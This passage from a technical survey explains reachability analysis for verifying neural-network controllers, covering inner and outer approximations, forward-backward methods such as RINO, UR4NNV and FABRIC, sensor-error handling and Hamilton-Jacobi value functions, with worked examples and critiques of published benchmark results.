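The same formula covers disturbances. A state is robustly reachable if, for every permitted disturbance w, some initial state leads to it, so the initial variables widen the range and the disturbance narrows it.

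For example, let the final state be u² − 2w, where the initial value u and the disturbance w both lie between 2 and 3. The value at the centre is 1.25. The slope in u is at least 4 and the slope in w is always 2 in size, so the inner range is

- 1.25 ± (2 + 1) = [−1.75, 4.25] if some u and some w are enough;
- 1.25 ± (2 − 1) = [0.25, 2.25] if every w must allow some u.

The true ranges are [−2, 5] and [0, 3], so a final state of 4 is reachable under some disturbances but not all, while a final state of 2 is reachable under every disturbance.

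If the robust inner set contains an unsafe state, then for every disturbance, some initial state leads there. That initial state may depend on the disturbance, so there may be no single initial state that leads there under all disturbances. Goubault and Putot note that requiring one choice to work against every disturbance is a stronger property and may be the right one when disturbances cannot be observed. Their 2023 slides, *Set-based methods for the analysis of dynamical systems*, extend the approach to general combinations of "for all" and "there exists", and their lecture *Inner- and outer-approximation of general quantified expressions* includes a method for several variables at once.

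### When a simulation is enough

A validated simulation of one violating run gives the engineer a specific starting state to examine, whereas an inner set proves only that some starting state leads to a violation.

Two simulations can prove that a whole range of values is reachable for one variable at one moment. Without disturbances, the final value depends continuously on the initial state, so every value between the two results is also reachable. In the squaring example, runs from 2 and 3 prove that the complete range [4, 9] is reachable, while the slope rule gives only [4.25, 8.25]. A component-wise inner range therefore adds little when the extreme starting states are easy to guess, and is more useful when they are hard to guess.

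Inner sets have a clearer advantage for claims about regions in several variables or about all disturbances, since a finite number of runs leaves infinitely many cases untested. In an example by Goubault and Putot, a cannon has to fire over a wall at a target. The launch speed and angle can vary within given ranges, and the bullet's mass, between 11 and 15, is treated as a disturbance. The outer flowpipe clears the wall. The robust inner flowpipe contains every height from 3 to 4 at all times from 0.75 to 1, so for any mass in the range and any of these heights and times, some launch puts the bullet at that height at that time. Goubault and Putot call this property "sweep-avoid" because the trajectories cover the whole target and avoid the wall.

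Such coverage shows that every point of the target can be reached, whereas reach-avoid, as defined so far for the controllers, requires every trajectory to arrive there. An inner set computed backward from a goal instead identifies starting states that are certain to succeed.

### RINO's results

Goubault and Putot tested RINO on 14 combinations of plant and controller. For each state variable in turn, the table gives the width of the inner range at the end of the run as a percentage of the outer range's width. A dash means the inner range is empty. B1 to B5 are small benchmark systems with two or three variables.

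| System | Controller | Duration | Inner width as % of outer | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, discrete | sigmoid | 75 steps | 51, 50 | 35 s |
| Mountain car, continuous | sigmoid | 75 | –, – | 31 s |
| Oscillating cart | tanh | 5 | 49, 70, –, – | 1.6 s |
| Oscillating cart | sigmoid | 5 | 25, 66, –, – | 1.7 s |
| Car following | tanh | 5 | 100, 100, 100, 74, –, – | 6 s |
| B1 | tanh | 7 | –, – | 0.7 s |
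| B1 | sigmoid | 7 | 25, – | 0.6 s |
| B2 | sigmoid | 1.8 | –, – | 0.2 s |
| B3 | tanh | 6 | 31, – | 1.3 s |
| B3 | sigmoid | 6 | 30, – | 1.4 s |
| B4 | tanh | 1 | –, 58, – | 0.1 s |
| B4 | sigmoid | 1 | –, 55, – | 0.1 s |
| B5 | tanh | 2 | –, –, – | 2.7 s |
| B5 | sigmoid | 2 | –, –, – | 1.6 s |

Only 15 of the 40 ranges are non-empty. The three complete ones belong to the leading car in the car-following problem. The network doesn't influence that car, and its equations are almost linear, so the smallest and largest sensitivities nearly coincide. For the car behind, RINO finds an inner range for the position but none for the speed or acceleration.

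Inner ranges can become empty in short runs as well as long ones. B2 has no inner range left after only nine control periods, while the discrete mountain car's inner ranges are still about half as wide as the outer ones in both variables after 75 steps. For the continuous version of the mountain car, RINO finds no inner range. Goubault and Putot say this loss of accuracy still needs investigation.

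The sigmoid controller for B1 provably fails. B1 has the equations x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = ux₂² − x₁, with x₁ starting between 0.8 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.5 and 0.6. To meet the requirement, x₁ must never exceed 1. The outer flowpipe and the inner range of x₁ both cross this limit, so the controller violates the requirement.

This case is easy to find by simulation. With u = 0, the system would be a plain spring, and from the upper corner x₁ would peak at 1.08 after about 0.6 seconds. Goubault and Putot's sample trajectories fill almost the entire outer range. The joint inner set of x₁ and x₂ fits well at first, but the sampled states soon lie nearly on a curve, and a proof that needed both variables at a late time would fail.

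Smaller time steps don't necessarily help. When Goubault and Putot reduced the integration step for this system from 0.05 to 0.01, the final outer range of x₁ became 82 per cent wider and its inner range disappeared. Shorter steps mean more frequent enclosures, as with the rotating square. On most of the other systems, the results hardly changed.

RINO was much faster than Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN\*, the successor of ReachNN, even though only RINO computes inner sets. The table of running times shows that it was 39 to 501 times as fast as Verisig 2.0 and 9 to 215 times as fast as ReachNN\*, but the accompanying text gives an overall range of 13 to 638.5. RINO's outer ranges were mostly about as wide as Verisig 2.0's, though not on every system. For B2, Verisig 2.0's final range was 2.6 times as wide as RINO's for the first variable but 40 per cent narrower for the second.

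The figures for the oscillating cart need more caution. With the tanh controller, RINO places the arm's final angular velocity between 0.307 and 0.332, and Verisig 2.0 places it between 0.492 and 0.524. These intervals don't overlap, but two over-approximations of the same reachable set must, since both contain it. Either the tools analysed different loops or one result is wrong. The control period may explain the difference, since Goubault and Putot list 0.1 seconds for the cart and the competition uses 0.5. Both results lie inside the competition's target for the cart's position and velocity, so they agree on the reach verdict.

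### Under-approximating ReLU networks

The slope rule works poorly for ReLU networks, because a neuron that may be on or off has a slope of either 0 or 1. In *UR4NNV*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead use polytopes, each stored as a list of corner points. They apply each layer's weights and biases exactly to the corners. A ReLU neuron then leaves the part of the polytope on its positive side unchanged and flattens the rest onto zero.

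Following both parts would double the number of polytopes at every undecided neuron, so UR4NNV picks one part at random. Suppose a triangle has corners (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 2), and the neuron acts on the first coordinate. If the method picks the positive part, it keeps the last two corners. The edges from these corners to (−1, 0) meet the vertical axis at (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the method replaces (−1, 0) with one of these points. The new triangle has an area of 1, compared with 1.5 for the exact positive part, but it lies within the true output and still has only three corners.

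One pass through the network gives one such polytope. If any of it lies outside the permitted outputs, the network violates the property. Otherwise, the method starts again with new random choices.

Liang and colleagues tested UR4NNV on 44 pairs of properties and ACAS Xu networks. It settled 39, with a limit of one minute per run and up to 20 runs per pair. Three methods based on over-approximation settled none. Marabou, an exact solver, settled all 44 but took 52,515 seconds. Running UR4NNV first, then Marabou only on the remaining pairs, reduced the time to 10,861 seconds.

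The score of 39 to 0 is weak evidence of the methods' relative strength, because Marabou classifies 43 of the 44 properties as false, and an over-approximation can prove a violation only if it lies entirely outside the permitted region. The comparison doesn't include a plain search for violating inputs, which would have been a more informative baseline because a single such input disproves a property and evaluating a network at one point takes almost no time.

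If UR4NNV finds no violation, it reports that the property holds with a "confidence level", which is the share of randomly sampled outputs that lie in the convex hull of all the polytopes found so far. This measures how much of the output the search has covered, not the probability that the property is true. In one test, the level settled at around 40 per cent for a property that Marabou had disproved, apparently on the same network. Liang and colleagues call the level a preliminary reference and recommend the method mainly for falsification.

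The UR4NNV paper describes its method as the first use of under-approximation in neural-network verification, although RINO had computed inner sets for control loops two years earlier. UR4NNV analyses only the network, and its output sets can't be passed directly to a plant. In the small loop with u = −x and x between −1 and 1, every command between −1 and 1 occurs, but the command 1 never occurs with the state 1. An under-approximation of the loop would have to record which state produces each command, for example by carrying the state through the network as extra coordinates of the polytope.

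## Working backward from the goal and the unsafe set

Reachability analysis can also run backward in time. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues combine backward and forward analysis in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026). FABRIC follows the closed loop forward from the initial set for most of the time span, works backward from the goal or the unsafe set for the remaining steps, and compares the two results where they meet.

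### States that must arrive and states that may arrive

Suppose the next state of a loop is 0.9x + w, where the disturbance w can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1, and the target runs from −1 to 1. From x = 1.1, the next state lies somewhere between 0.89 and 1.09, so it may land in the target or miss it. Whether 1.1 belongs to the backward set therefore depends on the definition. Let next(x, t) be all states that the loop can reach from x in t steps. The two definitions are

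must(X, t) = { x : next(x, t) ⊆ X },

may(X, t) = { x : next(x, t) ∩ X ≠ ∅ }.

One step back from the target, the must set is [−1, 1] and the may set is about [−1.22, 1.22]. A start at 1.1 is in the may set but not the must set, so it can reach the target but isn't guaranteed to. A proof that the system reaches a goal therefore needs the must set, while a proof that it avoids an unsafe set needs the may set. Without disturbances, each state has only one successor, so the two sets are the same.

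*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, January 2026) described the first version of the method. It applied the must definition to both the goal and the unsafe set, so a start at 1.1 would count as safe when it is not. The error seems confined to the definition, since the proposed computation already searched for any disturbance that leads to the target and so enclosed the may set. The March paper defines the two sets separately.

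A different kind of backward set contains the states from which some permitted input can steer the plant to the target. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) uses such sets to train a controller. These sets can't verify an existing network, because the network may apply a different input.

### Which approximation each proof needs

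Manganaris and colleagues explain that one can prove a system avoids an unsafe set by showing either that the forward reachable set misses the unsafe set or that the current state lies outside the backward set computed from the unsafe set. Tools can usually only approximate the backward set, and each conclusion remains valid only if any error is in one particular direction.

| Backward set | Approximation | Test | Conclusion |
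|---|---|---|---|
| must set of the goal | under | contains the whole forward set | every trajectory arrives |
| may set of the unsafe set | over | misses the forward set | no trajectory becomes unsafe |
| may set of the goal | over | misses the forward set | no trajectory arrives at that step |
| must set of the unsafe set | under | contains an initial state | the system is unsafe |

The forward set is an over-approximation in the first three rows, and FABRIC uses the first two. An over-approximated backward set would not work in the first row, because it could include states that miss the goal. An under-approximated backward set would not work in the second, because it could leave out states from which a collision is possible. Below, "inner set" means an under-approximated must set, and "outer set" means an over-approximated may set.

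### Why a network is hard to run backward

A network gives one output for each input, but many inputs can give the same output. For example, a ReLU neuron's output of zero could come from any input that is zero or negative.

The inputs that lead to a target can also lie in separate regions. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x, so outputs from 1 to 2 come from inputs between −2 and −1 and from inputs between 1 and 2. The smallest interval containing both regions runs from −2 to 2, which includes x = 0, whose output of 0 is outside the target. Albool and Shoukry (2026) note in *BernBRS* that exact methods mostly work only for piecewise-linear networks, such as ReLU networks, and need exhaustive computation even there.

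A good controller makes working backward harder. If the loop shrinks every deviation by 10 per cent per step, each backward step enlarges it by 11 per cent, and five backward steps enlarge it by 69 per cent, so the true backward set grows even without approximation error. Methods that compute backward tubes on a grid over the state space avoid inverting the network, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

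### The outer set

FABRIC also avoids inverting the network, by searching for states whose successors, computed forward, lie in the target. It starts from an operating domain, a box that should contain every state the system visits. Among the states in this box that have at least one successor in the target, FABRIC finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable. These ranges form the outer set.

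Each search is a mixed-integer linear program in which integer variables encode whether the network's ReLU neurons are on or off. The program encloses the plant's nonlinear functions between surfaces made of flat pieces, as CLIPPER does. These surfaces fit poorly over a large domain, so the first outer set is usually too big. A procedure called DRiPy therefore takes this set as the new domain, builds tighter surfaces over it and repeats the search. It stops after ten rounds, or earlier if a round reduces the set's volume by less than 1 per cent.

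A one-variable example with interval bounds shows why this helps. Let the next state be x − 0.1x², the target [1, 1.2] and the domain [0, 4]. Any predecessor x of a target state y satisfies x = y + 0.1x². Over the whole domain, 0.1x² lies between 0 and 1.6, so x must lie in [1, 2.8]. Over this interval, 0.1x² lies between 0.1 and 0.784, so x must lie in [1.1, 1.98]. The next round gives [1.12, 1.59], and further rounds approach the exact answer, [1.127, 1.394].

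To go back several steps, FABRIC can use each outer set as the target for the next step. This is fast, but enclosing the set in a box each time leads to the wrapping effect. Alternatively, it can put several steps into one program, which preserves the relations between them but takes longer to solve.

### The inner set

An inner set must lie inside the outer set, so FABRIC searches there for a large box. It then computes an over-approximation of the box's successors and accepts the box if that over-approximation fits inside the target. Akinwande and colleagues propose three ways to choose the box.

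- SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre, by a different factor for each variable. It repeats the forward test many times to find the largest factors that pass, and the inner box always has the same centre as the outer one.
- CRISP samples many points in the outer set and keeps those whose successors lie in the target. It then fits the largest possible box inside the convex hull of these points. The box can be anywhere in the outer set, but it may include bad states if the true set has a hole.
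- CLEAN keeps the sampled points that fail and looks for the largest box that contains none of them. It can work around holes, but the optimisation needs extra whole-number variables for every failed point.

Sampling in CRISP and CLEAN produces only a candidate box, because points between the samples may fail. The guarantee comes from the forward test on the whole box. If the test fails, the method searches again inside the rejected box. After ten failed attempts, it returns the empty set.

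The forward test can also reject a box that contains only states that lead to the target. In the one-variable example, every state in [1.13, 1.39] leads to the target, but the box fails because interval arithmetic treats x and x² as independent and places the successors between 0.94 and 1.26. Shrinking the box around its centre until it passes gives about [1.18, 1.34], which is 59 per cent as wide as the true set. If the width shrank by the same proportion in each of six variables, the inner set would have 4 per cent of the true set's volume.

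### Where the two analyses meet

FABRIC splits a run of T = F + B steps into F forward steps and B backward steps. To prove arrival, it checks that the forward set at step F lies inside the inner set computed B steps back from the goal. Passing this check proves that all trajectories are in the goal at the same step, so the check can fail on a system whose trajectories arrive at different times.

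Proving avoidance takes more checks, because a trajectory may enter the unsafe set at any of the remaining steps and then leave it. FABRIC combines the outer sets for 0 through B backward steps. The forward set at step F must not intersect any of them, and no forward set up to step F may intersect the unsafe set.

Working backward lets the forward analysis stop early, before its sets grow too large. But a backward step usually takes more computation than a forward one, so Akinwande and colleagues give at least three quarters of the steps to the forward analysis. They use 15 forward and 5 backward steps for the oscillating cart, 47 and 3 for the unicycle, and 8 and 2 for attitude control. The user has to choose the split in advance.

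### How large the backward sets are

Akinwande and colleagues adapted these three problems from ARCH-COMP but used discrete time, changed the goals and trained new controllers. Each problem has three networks: one with half as many neurons as the competition's controller, one with the same number and one with twice as many.

The first experiment compared DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, an earlier tool, on outer sets computed five steps back. The table gives the volume of each set and the computing time for the medium networks.

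| System | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy, single round | DRiPy, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating cart | 0.14 in 1.1 s | 0.16 in 2.6 s | 0.041 in 5.2 s |
| Unicycle | 1,700 in 4,981 s | 151 in 55 s | 42 in 125 s |
| Attitude control | 373,000 in 1,903 s | 25,700 in 91 s | 125 in 1,060 s |

The attitude problem's operating domain has a volume of about 593,000. HyBReach-MILP's outer set fills 63 per cent of it, so it is almost useless for a proof, while DRiPy's final set fills 0.02 per cent. Part of the gap comes from the limit of 900 seconds per optimisation, which HyBReach-MILP often exceeded. The unicycle's time of 125 seconds is also unusually short, since the same procedure took 1,898 seconds with the small network and 1,611 seconds with the large one.

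Akinwande and colleagues used BURNS as the baseline for inner sets, reimplementing it from its published description. The volumes are again for the medium networks, five steps back.

| System | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating cart | 0.00064 in 33 s | 0.00002 in 7 s | 0.00038 in 9 s | 0.000002 in 7 s |
| Unicycle | empty, 1,524 s | 0.006 in 126 s | 0.034 in 117 s | 0.015 in 36 s |
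| Attitude control | failed | 0.00013 in 18,528 s | 0.00067 in 5,724 s | 0.00045 in 14,280 s |

BURNS finds the largest set for the cart but does not confirm it with a forward test. It finds nothing usable on the other two problems. For attitude control, it samples up to 50 million points across the six-dimensional domain, but too few lead to the goal. CRISP and CLEAN sample only inside the outer set, which is thousands of times smaller than the domain.

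The inner sets are larger than their volumes suggest. The attitude goal has a volume of 1, and CRISP's inner set has less than a thousandth of that, but a six-dimensional box with the same volume as the inner set and equal sides would have sides of 0.30. The forward set still has to fit inside the inner set in all six variables at once.

### Whether the combination saves time

The final experiment compared FABRIC with a purely forward method. One forward run can check both arrival and avoidance, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. All times are in seconds.

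| System and network | Forward only | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid | FABRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating cart, medium | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Unicycle, medium | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Unicycle, large | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude control, medium | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |
| Attitude control, large | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

FABRIC is two to four times as fast on the unicycle but slower on the other two systems. For attitude control, it is faster on the avoid part but slower on the reach part, where it has to find and certify inner sets. Sharing work between the reach and avoid runs could reduce the total times, since both begin with forward analysis from the same initial set.

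Surprisingly, replacing only three of the unicycle's 50 steps saves over three quarters of the time. The last forward steps may be especially hard to compute because the sets are largest there, but the published times don't show how long each step took.

The published test data also have problems. The results list times but no verdicts, although the discussion treats the properties as verified. Yet the cart cannot reach its goal as printed, which requires a position between 0.5 and 1.5 within 2 seconds and a velocity between −0.5 and 0.5. The cart leaves those positions within half a second, while it is still moving too fast. After 2 seconds the spring has carried it to about −0.9, and the weight can change that by less than 0.2. The unicycle starts at a speed of about 1.5, but the printed operating domain allows speeds only up to 1. Backward analysis finds dangerous states only inside the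 domain, so an avoid proof would not cover a vehicle still going faster than 1 at the meeting point. Both problems may be misprints, but the times are better evidence of the method's speed than of these controllers' safety.

### What an empty or tiny inner set means

An empty inner set means only that the tool failed to certify any state that reaches the goal, and such states may still exist. If the forward set does not fit inside the inner set, the reach part is inconclusive, and the tool has to try another method, a different meeting point or a longer forward run.

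The two-neuron network from the navigation section shows how much an inner set can miss. For x between −2 and 0, its output N(x) lies between 0.5x + 0.5 and 0.5x + 1. Let the target be all outputs of zero or less. The upper line is zero or less only at x = −2, so the inner set is that single point. The lower line is positive for every x above −1, so the outer set is [−2, −1]. The outer set is exact, since half of all inputs, those in [−2, −1], reach the target.

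Albool and Shoukry observed the same effect on image classifiers. They chose targets that about half of each input box would reach, then applied an earlier CROWN-based backward method that they had extended to compute an inner set as well. The inner set was empty in all 108 runs, and in 105 of them the outer set was the entire box. The method typically split the box into about 4,000 pieces, which is enough to halve the ranges of only 12 pixels out of several hundred or more.

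The BernBRS method computes inner and outer sets together and can split the ranges of neurons as well as inputs. On average, its inner sets contained between 2 and 85 per cent of the true set, depending on the network. It works only for networks with a special polynomial activation function.

Albool and Shoukry also used BernBRS to work backward from falls of a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. Its inner sets contain states from which the robot is certain to fall within a second, so here a non-empty inner set proves failure. The proof holds for a linearised model of the robot, and the simulation itself can behave differently when the feet touch or leave the ground.

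### Emergency braking

Backward analysis has had its clearest success in avoid proofs, which need no inner set. In the emergency-braking problem, the earlier study by Cai and colleagues left 3,868 of the 10,000 cells undecided. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) settles all of them.

The procedure first simulates many runs from each cell and marks the cell as falsified if any run violates the requirement. It then tries forward analysis, splitting and a joint analysis of several steps. If these fail, it carries the forward set to an intermediate step and uses backward analysis to show that this set can't reach the unsafe region in the time left.

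The procedure verified 6,536 cells and falsified 3,464. Backward analysis decided 3,774 of the verified cells, more than all the other methods together. The earlier study had already verified 2,669 of those 3,774 by other means, so backward analysis was not necessary for them. The computation took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, nearly all of it on the cells that the earlier study had left undecided.

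The proofs apply to a system in which a neural network generates the camera images. They hold for a real camera only to the extent that the generated images match what that camera would record.

### Exact backward sets

For a ReLU network, a tool can in principle compute the backward set exactly. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) does this with hybrid zonotopes. A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope in which some coefficients can only be −1 or 1 and linear equations constrain the coefficients. Each choice of the binary coefficients gives one convex piece, so a single hybrid zonotope can represent many separate regions.

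The graph of a ReLU neuron consists of two straight segments, and one binary coefficient can select between them. This lets Zhang and Xu represent all pairs of a starting state and the state it leads to after a given number of steps. The forward set consists of the final states of the pairs that start in the initial set, and the backward set consists of the starting states of the pairs that end in the target. For the absolute-value network, this method gives a backward set of two separate intervals, from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2.

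If the backward sets are computed exactly, the verdict is never inconclusive. The system is safe if the backward set of the unsafe region does not intersect the initial set at any step. If they do intersect, each state in the intersection is the start of a run that reaches the unsafe region.

The number of neurons that can be either on or off limits this approach. Each one adds four ordinary generators, one binary coefficient and three equations at every step. The description of the set grows linearly with the number of these neurons, but the number of possible pieces can double with each one. Checking whether two such sets overlap requires solving a mixed-integer program, which can take exponential time. This is usually a bigger problem for backward analysis, because it has to consider the whole operating domain, where more neurons can be either on or off than in a small initial set.

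To limit the size, Zhang and Xu keep only a fixed number of neurons exact and enclose the graph of each other neuron in a triangle. The exact neurons are those whose triangles would be largest. For an input range from l to u, the triangle's area is −lu/2. In the two-neuron example, the ranges −1 to 3 and −2 to 2 give areas of 1.5 and 2, so the second neuron would stay exact. The relaxed set is an over-approximation, so it can still prove avoidance but can't replace the inner set that a reach proof needs.

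Zhang and Xu's main example is a small system of two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables. Recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs, represent both the plant and the controller and have 12 memory units in total. Over four steps of 0.1 seconds, at most nine neurons are undecided, so even the exact set has no more than 512 pieces. The backward set contains every state in the initial set that leads to a chosen unsafe region after the four steps, and Zhang and Xu use it to construct the violating runs. They report no computing times. The result is exact for the two networks, but the plant network only approximates the real carts, and they give no bound on its error.

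## A rover with sensor error: noise that does not stop at the start

Nearly all the proofs so far include uncertainty only in the initial state and assume that the network then receives the true state at every sample. Real controllers depend on sensors, and a sensor that measures position inaccurately at the start will usually do so again at the next reading.

### A loop that passes the wrong test

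Suppose that a plant's next state is x + u, and the controller sets u to −0.5 times its reading, x + e, where e is the sensor error. The next state is then

x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e.

The state starts within 1 of zero and must be within 0.05 of zero after five steps. With a perfect sensor, each step halves the state, so the requirement holds. If the sensor error e can take any value between −0.1 and 0.1 at each reading, the worst error adds 0.05 per step, and a radius r becomes 0.5r + 0.05.

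| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius with a perfect sensor | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| Radius with sensor error | 1 | 0.55 | 0.325 | 0.213 | 0.156 | 0.128 |

The second radius never falls below 0.1, however long the loop runs. A run that starts at 1 with a constant error of −0.1 passes through every value in the lower row, so these values are not the result of over-approximation and the verdict is "falsified". Knowing the starting state exactly would not help, since the same constant error moves the state from zero to 0.097 in five steps.

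This controller would easily pass a robustness test that enlarges only the initial set. Without sensor error, the requirement holds for all starting states within 1.6 of zero. But with the original initial set, the controller tolerates a sensor error of only about 0.019. The noise levels certified for the quadrotor and the cart-pole cover only noise in the initial state, so they don't show how large a recurring error those controllers can handle.

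No other controller could guarantee a radius below 0.1 for this plant and sensor. If one run starts at 0.1 with a constant error of −0.1, and another starts at −0.1 with a constant error of 0.1, the sensor reads zero in both and the controller issues the same command. The two states then move by the same amount, so they stay 0.2 apart and their readings stay equal. At every step, at least one state is therefore 0.1 or more from zero, and only a better sensor or a wider target would help.

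### A new error variable at every reading

A flowpipe can include sensor error if the tool adds a new variable for each reading. Let s be the starting state and 0.1εₖ the error at reading k, with s and every εₖ between −1 and 1. After two steps, the state is

0.25s − 0.025ε₀ − 0.05ε₁.

The part of the reachable set that depends on the initial state shrinks, but each sensor reading adds another error term. The sets are therefore wider and more complicated than they would be without sensor error. In the cart-pole problem, errors in all four state variables would add four error variables per reading, or 2,000 over 500 readings, so a tool would have to merge most of them into simpler shapes and lose some precision.

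Using one variable for all the readings would take less computation but would be unsound. If the controller multiplies its reading by −1.5 instead of −0.5, the state after two steps is 0.25x + 0.75e₀ − 1.5e₁. With a single variable e for both errors, the last two terms combine to −0.75e, which is at most 0.075 in size. But the sensor can be wrong by 0.1 at the first reading and by −0.1 at the second, which moves the state by 0.225.

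Trapiello and colleagues give every variable a unique number so that their tool can identify which terms can cancel. Their reachable sets allow a separate disturbance at each step, but it acts on the plant, not on the network's input.

A sensor error affects the plant through the network, so Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, enlarge the box of possible network inputs by the sensor error and compute linear bounds on the network over this larger box. They then use linear programs to find the most extreme next states under the worst errors. They applied the method to a quadrotor model with six state variables, sensor errors of up to 0.001 and plant disturbances of up to 0.005. Computing the reachable sets for 12 steps took 4.9 seconds. They plot these sets but test a goal and an unsafe set only for a smaller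 system without noise.

### The value function

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) proposes RoVer-CoRe, which assigns each state a number that represents danger instead of moving a set of states through the control loop. It uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which solves a partial differential equation to compute the worst outcome from every state in a region.

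The method starts from a function l(x) that is positive outside the unsafe set and zero or negative inside it, such as the distance to an obstacle. The value V(x, t) is the lowest l that the system, starting from state x at time t, reaches by the end of the run, T, under the most harmful sensor errors. Some permitted sequence of errors leads to a collision exactly when V(x, t) is zero or negative. The states with V(x, 0) ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, which corresponds to the may set of the unsafe region in the previous section, but for any arrival time up to T.

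For example, let a plant's next state be 2x + u, and let the controller set u to −0.8(x + e), with e again between −0.1 and 0.1. The next state is 1.2x − 0.8e. States of 1 and above are unsafe, so l(x) = 1 − x. Starting from 0.5, the loop produces these states:

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with a perfect sensor | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.864 |
| State with the worst error, −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.896 | 1.155 |

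Over three steps, the value of the starting state is 0.136 with a perfect sensor and −0.155 with the worst error. The tube includes all starting states from 0.58 upward with the perfect sensor and from 0.41 upward with the worst error.

In continuous time, the value function satisfies V(x, T) = l(x) at the end of the run, and before that

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V } = 0.

The second term prevents V from exceeding the current distance. If V is smaller than that distance, the closest approach still lies ahead, so the first term must be zero, which means that V stays constant along the worst trajectory. The controller and the sensor error enter through H, the Hamiltonian:

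H = min over all permitted e of ∇V · f(x, N(x + e)).

Here ∇V lists the slope of V in each state variable, f gives the plant's rates of change, and N is the network. The minimum is attained at the error that makes V fall fastest. In the standard form of the method, the controller receives the true state and applies the best command. Lin and colleagues instead fix the controller, so only the errors and any disturbances to the plant can vary.

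Finding the worst e for a network is difficult because N is complicated, so the method uses alpha-beta-CROWN, the bound-propagation tool described in the navigation section, to bound the network's output over all readings within the error bound of x. It then lets the command take any value between these bounds. This range may include commands the network would never output, so using it can enlarge the tube but not shrink it.

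### The rover and the comparison with NNV

In one experiment, a rover drives at 1 metre per second towards a goal, and a round obstacle of radius 1 metre lies on its usual path. The state consists of two position coordinates and the heading. A network with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons sets the turning rate. The network's reading of the state may be wrong by up to 0.5 metres in each coordinate and 0.1 radians in heading.

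Lin and colleagues solved the equation on a grid with 100 points for each state variable, or a million in total. They compared the resulting tubes with those from NNV. The volumes in the table are in square metres times radians.

| Time span | RoVer-CoRe | NNV | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
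| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the growing ratio to the wrapping effect, which enlarges NNV's sets at every step. But both volumes include the obstacle, whose volume is about 19.7 when summed over all headings. Without the obstacle, the ratio does not grow. NNV's tube is 4.1 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's at 0.5 seconds and 3.6 times as large at 2.5 seconds.

The comparison is fair in that both tools analyse the same network, obstacle and error bounds, and NNV ran with its documented settings, which draw a new box around the set at each step. Lin and colleagues also tried a tighter setting without these boxes, which reduced the ratio at 1 second from 2.38 to 2.04 but was too slow for longer time spans.

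In other ways, the test favours RoVer-CoRe. NNV normally follows a given initial set forward, but here it had to run the equations backward from the obstacle. A grid method computes the whole tube at once, but an engineer who needs a verdict for one small initial set could use a forward flowpipe, which the experiment doesn't test. The tools also ran on different hardware, with RoVer-CoRe taking about 27 seconds on a graphics processor and NNV about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores.

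NNV is also not the strongest set-based tool available, since JuliaReach got better results on the unicycle and the single pendulum. The experiment therefore doesn't show that RoVer-CoRe would beat CORA or CROWN-Reach.

The tubes also verify only the avoid part of a reach-avoid specification. The experiments include simulated runs to the goal with a perfect sensor, but no proof that the rover will reach it. As with immrax, the analysis treats the controller as acting continuously, so it doesn't cover a network that holds its command between readings.

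### Driving in the dark and taxiing by camera

Lin and colleagues' main rover experiment is based on a NASA concept for driving on the Moon at night. The rover estimates its position from camera images, and in the dark its error grows by up to 0.1 metres per second in each coordinate and 0.02 radians per second in heading. Switching on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. Bounding the network over a 5-second horizon took about 30 minutes because it required 100 million combinations of state and time. Solving the equation took another 20 seconds.

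The network imitates an optimisation-based controller stored on a grid. For that original controller, the method can test the possible commands one by one, without CROWN. The network's tubes are larger than the original controller's, partly because the network imitates it imperfectly and partly because CROWN's bounds are loose. Lin and colleagues also used the tubes to calculate how long the rover can safely drive before it needs its lights.

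They compared the original controller's tube with 10,000 runs from each grid point, using random errors. These runs missed many unsafe states that the value function identified. The first loop in this section shows why. A constant error takes the state from zero to 0.097 in five steps. With independent errors spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, only about one run in 38,000 ends more than 0.09 from zero, so a test with 10,000 runs would probably find none.

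In another experiment, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimates its sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The error bounds come from a set of simulated test images. The method proves the aircraft safe for 20 seconds if the bounds cover up to 99.68 per cent of the errors in that set.

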